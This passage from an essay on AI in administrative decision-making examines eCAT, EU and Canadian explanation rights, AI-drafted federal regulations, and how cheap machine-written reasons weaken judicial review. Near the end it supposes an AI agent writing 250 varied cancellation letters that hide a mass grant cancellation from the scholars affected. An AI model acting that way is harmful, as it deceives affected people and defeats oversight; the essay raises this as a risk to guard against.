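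Software can also narrow the record before any lawyer reviews it. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes eCAT, a program that Social Security's disability examiners must use for initial claims. It leads them through a series of screens and produces the document that becomes the agency's official explanation. In one update, the agency changed the program so that examiners could no longer base a decision on a particular vocational rule, but did not change the regulation. Talbert argues that when a program blocks reasoning that the law allows, the record doesn't show the omission, so a judge has no reason to ask about it.

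An agent that interprets directives could do the same damage by overlooking a reasonable reading. Requiring it to list the readings it rejected reduces the risk, but only for readings it thought of. The scholar can supply a missing reading if she learns the test in time.

### Explanations in Europe and Canada

The European Union and Canada have rules specifically for automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people demand an explanation from an organization that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

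This right was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments taking effect that month had postponed the main duties for listed high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its start date may not have changed. But it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027. The scholar might not benefit even then, because research grants do not appear to be on the list of high-risk uses.

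Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making already applies to federal departments. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so it would still apply if an official signed the list. Departments must give people a meaningful explanation, with the level of detail depending on the system's impact. The directive mentions both the criteria the system applied and the main factors behind the decision, and "criteria" is close to what the memo calls a reading. But the directive is an internal government policy, so a department that ignores it mainly answers to the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued it.

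Neither text requires the government to disclose the readings it rejected. Under either one, the agency could tell the scholar that her abstract named no priority without telling her that it had considered a test based on her subject. American law requires the agency to give her less with the letter, but it can protect her more in court, where judges can overturn a decision under *State Farm* because the agency neglected an alternative.

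### AI-written regulations

In 2026, the American debate over AI and official reasons has mostly been about regulations. An agency writing a regulation must usually publish a proposal, take public comments and issue a detailed justification with the final rule.

Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), which carries ProPublica's reporting, describes the Transportation Department's plan to draft its rules with a version of Google's Gemini. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that the whole process up to White House review could take 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. An agency gives its reasons in the text that introduces a rule, and a presenter had described most of that text in the department's rules as "word salad", which Gemini could easily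 produce. According to one staff member, the department has already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it has not yet published.

Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, accepts that AI could greatly help regulators but thinks the department's plan would have the model make the decisions. Officials hope to hand over 80% to 90% of the work, and staff fear that they will be left with only proofreading. Ascher warns that courts often check a rule's justification closely for errors of fact and logic, so working too fast could lead a court to strike down the department's rule. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) notes a similar warning from former federal officials. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that agencies will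 find their decisions harder to explain and defend. These are predictions, and no court is known to have struck down a rule because a model wrote the reasons.

Agencies' use of AI may also lag behind their plans. The National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found that adoption at the EPA was "much more aspirational than real". The agency's inventory had 82 entries, and many of the tools in use did routine jobs like scheduling and comparing documents. The inventory listed only one deployed use as high-impact.

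The Ohio State law professor Bridget Dooling describes a more basic difficulty for challengers, who cannot attack a rule for improper use of AI unless they know the agency used it. In her abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), she writes that agencies do not say which rules they drafted with AI, and that the text can pass for a person's. Jones and Ünel similarly suggest in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that greater efficiency may mean less transparency.

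Disclosure alone would leave much in dispute, because "use" of a language model covers both correcting an agency's grammar and choosing its policy. According to another contribution to *Notice & Comment*, agencies can use a model at every stage of making a policy, in ways that are hard to classify, and the outcome will probably depend on the facts of each case. The interpretation memo would at least identify one choice that matters and record whether the agent or an official made it.

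A scholar with a grant needs that more than a regulated company does. The company can object to a proposed rule before it takes effect, but the scholar's first notice may be the letter ending her grant.

### Reasons that cost nothing to write

A model can write a sensible case for either Reading A or Reading B in under a minute, so a well-argued memo is weak evidence that the agency thought about the question.

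Written reasons used to be fairly good evidence of thought because they took effort. Producing a cogent account of a policy can be complicated and slow, as a post in the *Notice & Comment* symposium on AI and the APA observes, and language models can now turn out convincing prose even on technical subjects. A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. For a judge who starts out undecided,

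confidence that someone thought it through = C ÷ (C + N)

where C is the chance of a convincing memo after careful thought and N is the chance of one without it. Suppose unaided officials write a convincing memo 90% of the time when they have thought carefully and 30% of the time when they haven't. On reading one, the judge should be 75% confident that somebody did the thinking. With a model doing the writing, the figures might be 99% and 97%. The judge's confidence should then be about 50.5%, so the memo has told her almost nothing. (All four percentages are invented.)

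Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that if agencies keep their present incentives, AI may give them better-looking justifications without better decisions. He proposes holding agencies accountable for outcomes. He was answering Nick Caputo, who is more hopeful about AI in the bureaucracy but agrees that agencies need the right incentives. Caputo calls the danger "scrutability theater", in which an agency adopts AI to look open to inspection and carries on much as before. Well-meaning officials are also at risk. A post on *Notice & Comment* warns that a plausible explanation makes people more likely to rely on a wrong output.

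This objection is right about fluent prose, and judges should stop treating a polished memo as a sign of care. But courts could never be sure that an agency's stated reason was the true cause of its decision. When the SEC returned to the Court in 1947 with the same result and a new justification, probably few people believed the justification came first. The Court upheld the order anyway. *Chenery* was still useful because it tied the agency to a ground that others could test.

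The same applies to a reason from a model. The case for Reading B depends on the claim that an abstract's silence about the agency's priorities shows that the project does not serve them. The river study disproves that claim, however well the case is written. An agency that adopts a stated ground must also apply it consistently. If a silent abstract is reason to cancel a grant, the agency must cancel all 250, including any held by a university that a senator favors. A challenger who finds that one of them survived has good evidence that the real test was something else.

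With little extra effort, the agent could write the best case it can for each reading and give Ruiz both. If they seem equally strong, the text of the order does not settle the question, and she should record that she is making a policy choice. A judge would learn more from that admission, and from the date and number of grants recorded with it, than from another page of argument.

The reply is weaker where nobody checks, and most people who lose a grant never sue. Using an agent may also make a mass decision harder to recognize. In the humanities case, McMahon extended her early order to all the grantees partly because the government had treated them uniformly. An agent could instead write 250 different letters, each giving a plausible ground drawn from the project's abstract. The decisions would look like individual judgments, and each scholar might suppose that only her grant had been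 cancelled. If every letter had to cite the memo and give the number of grants cancelled under the same reading, the scholars could find one another.
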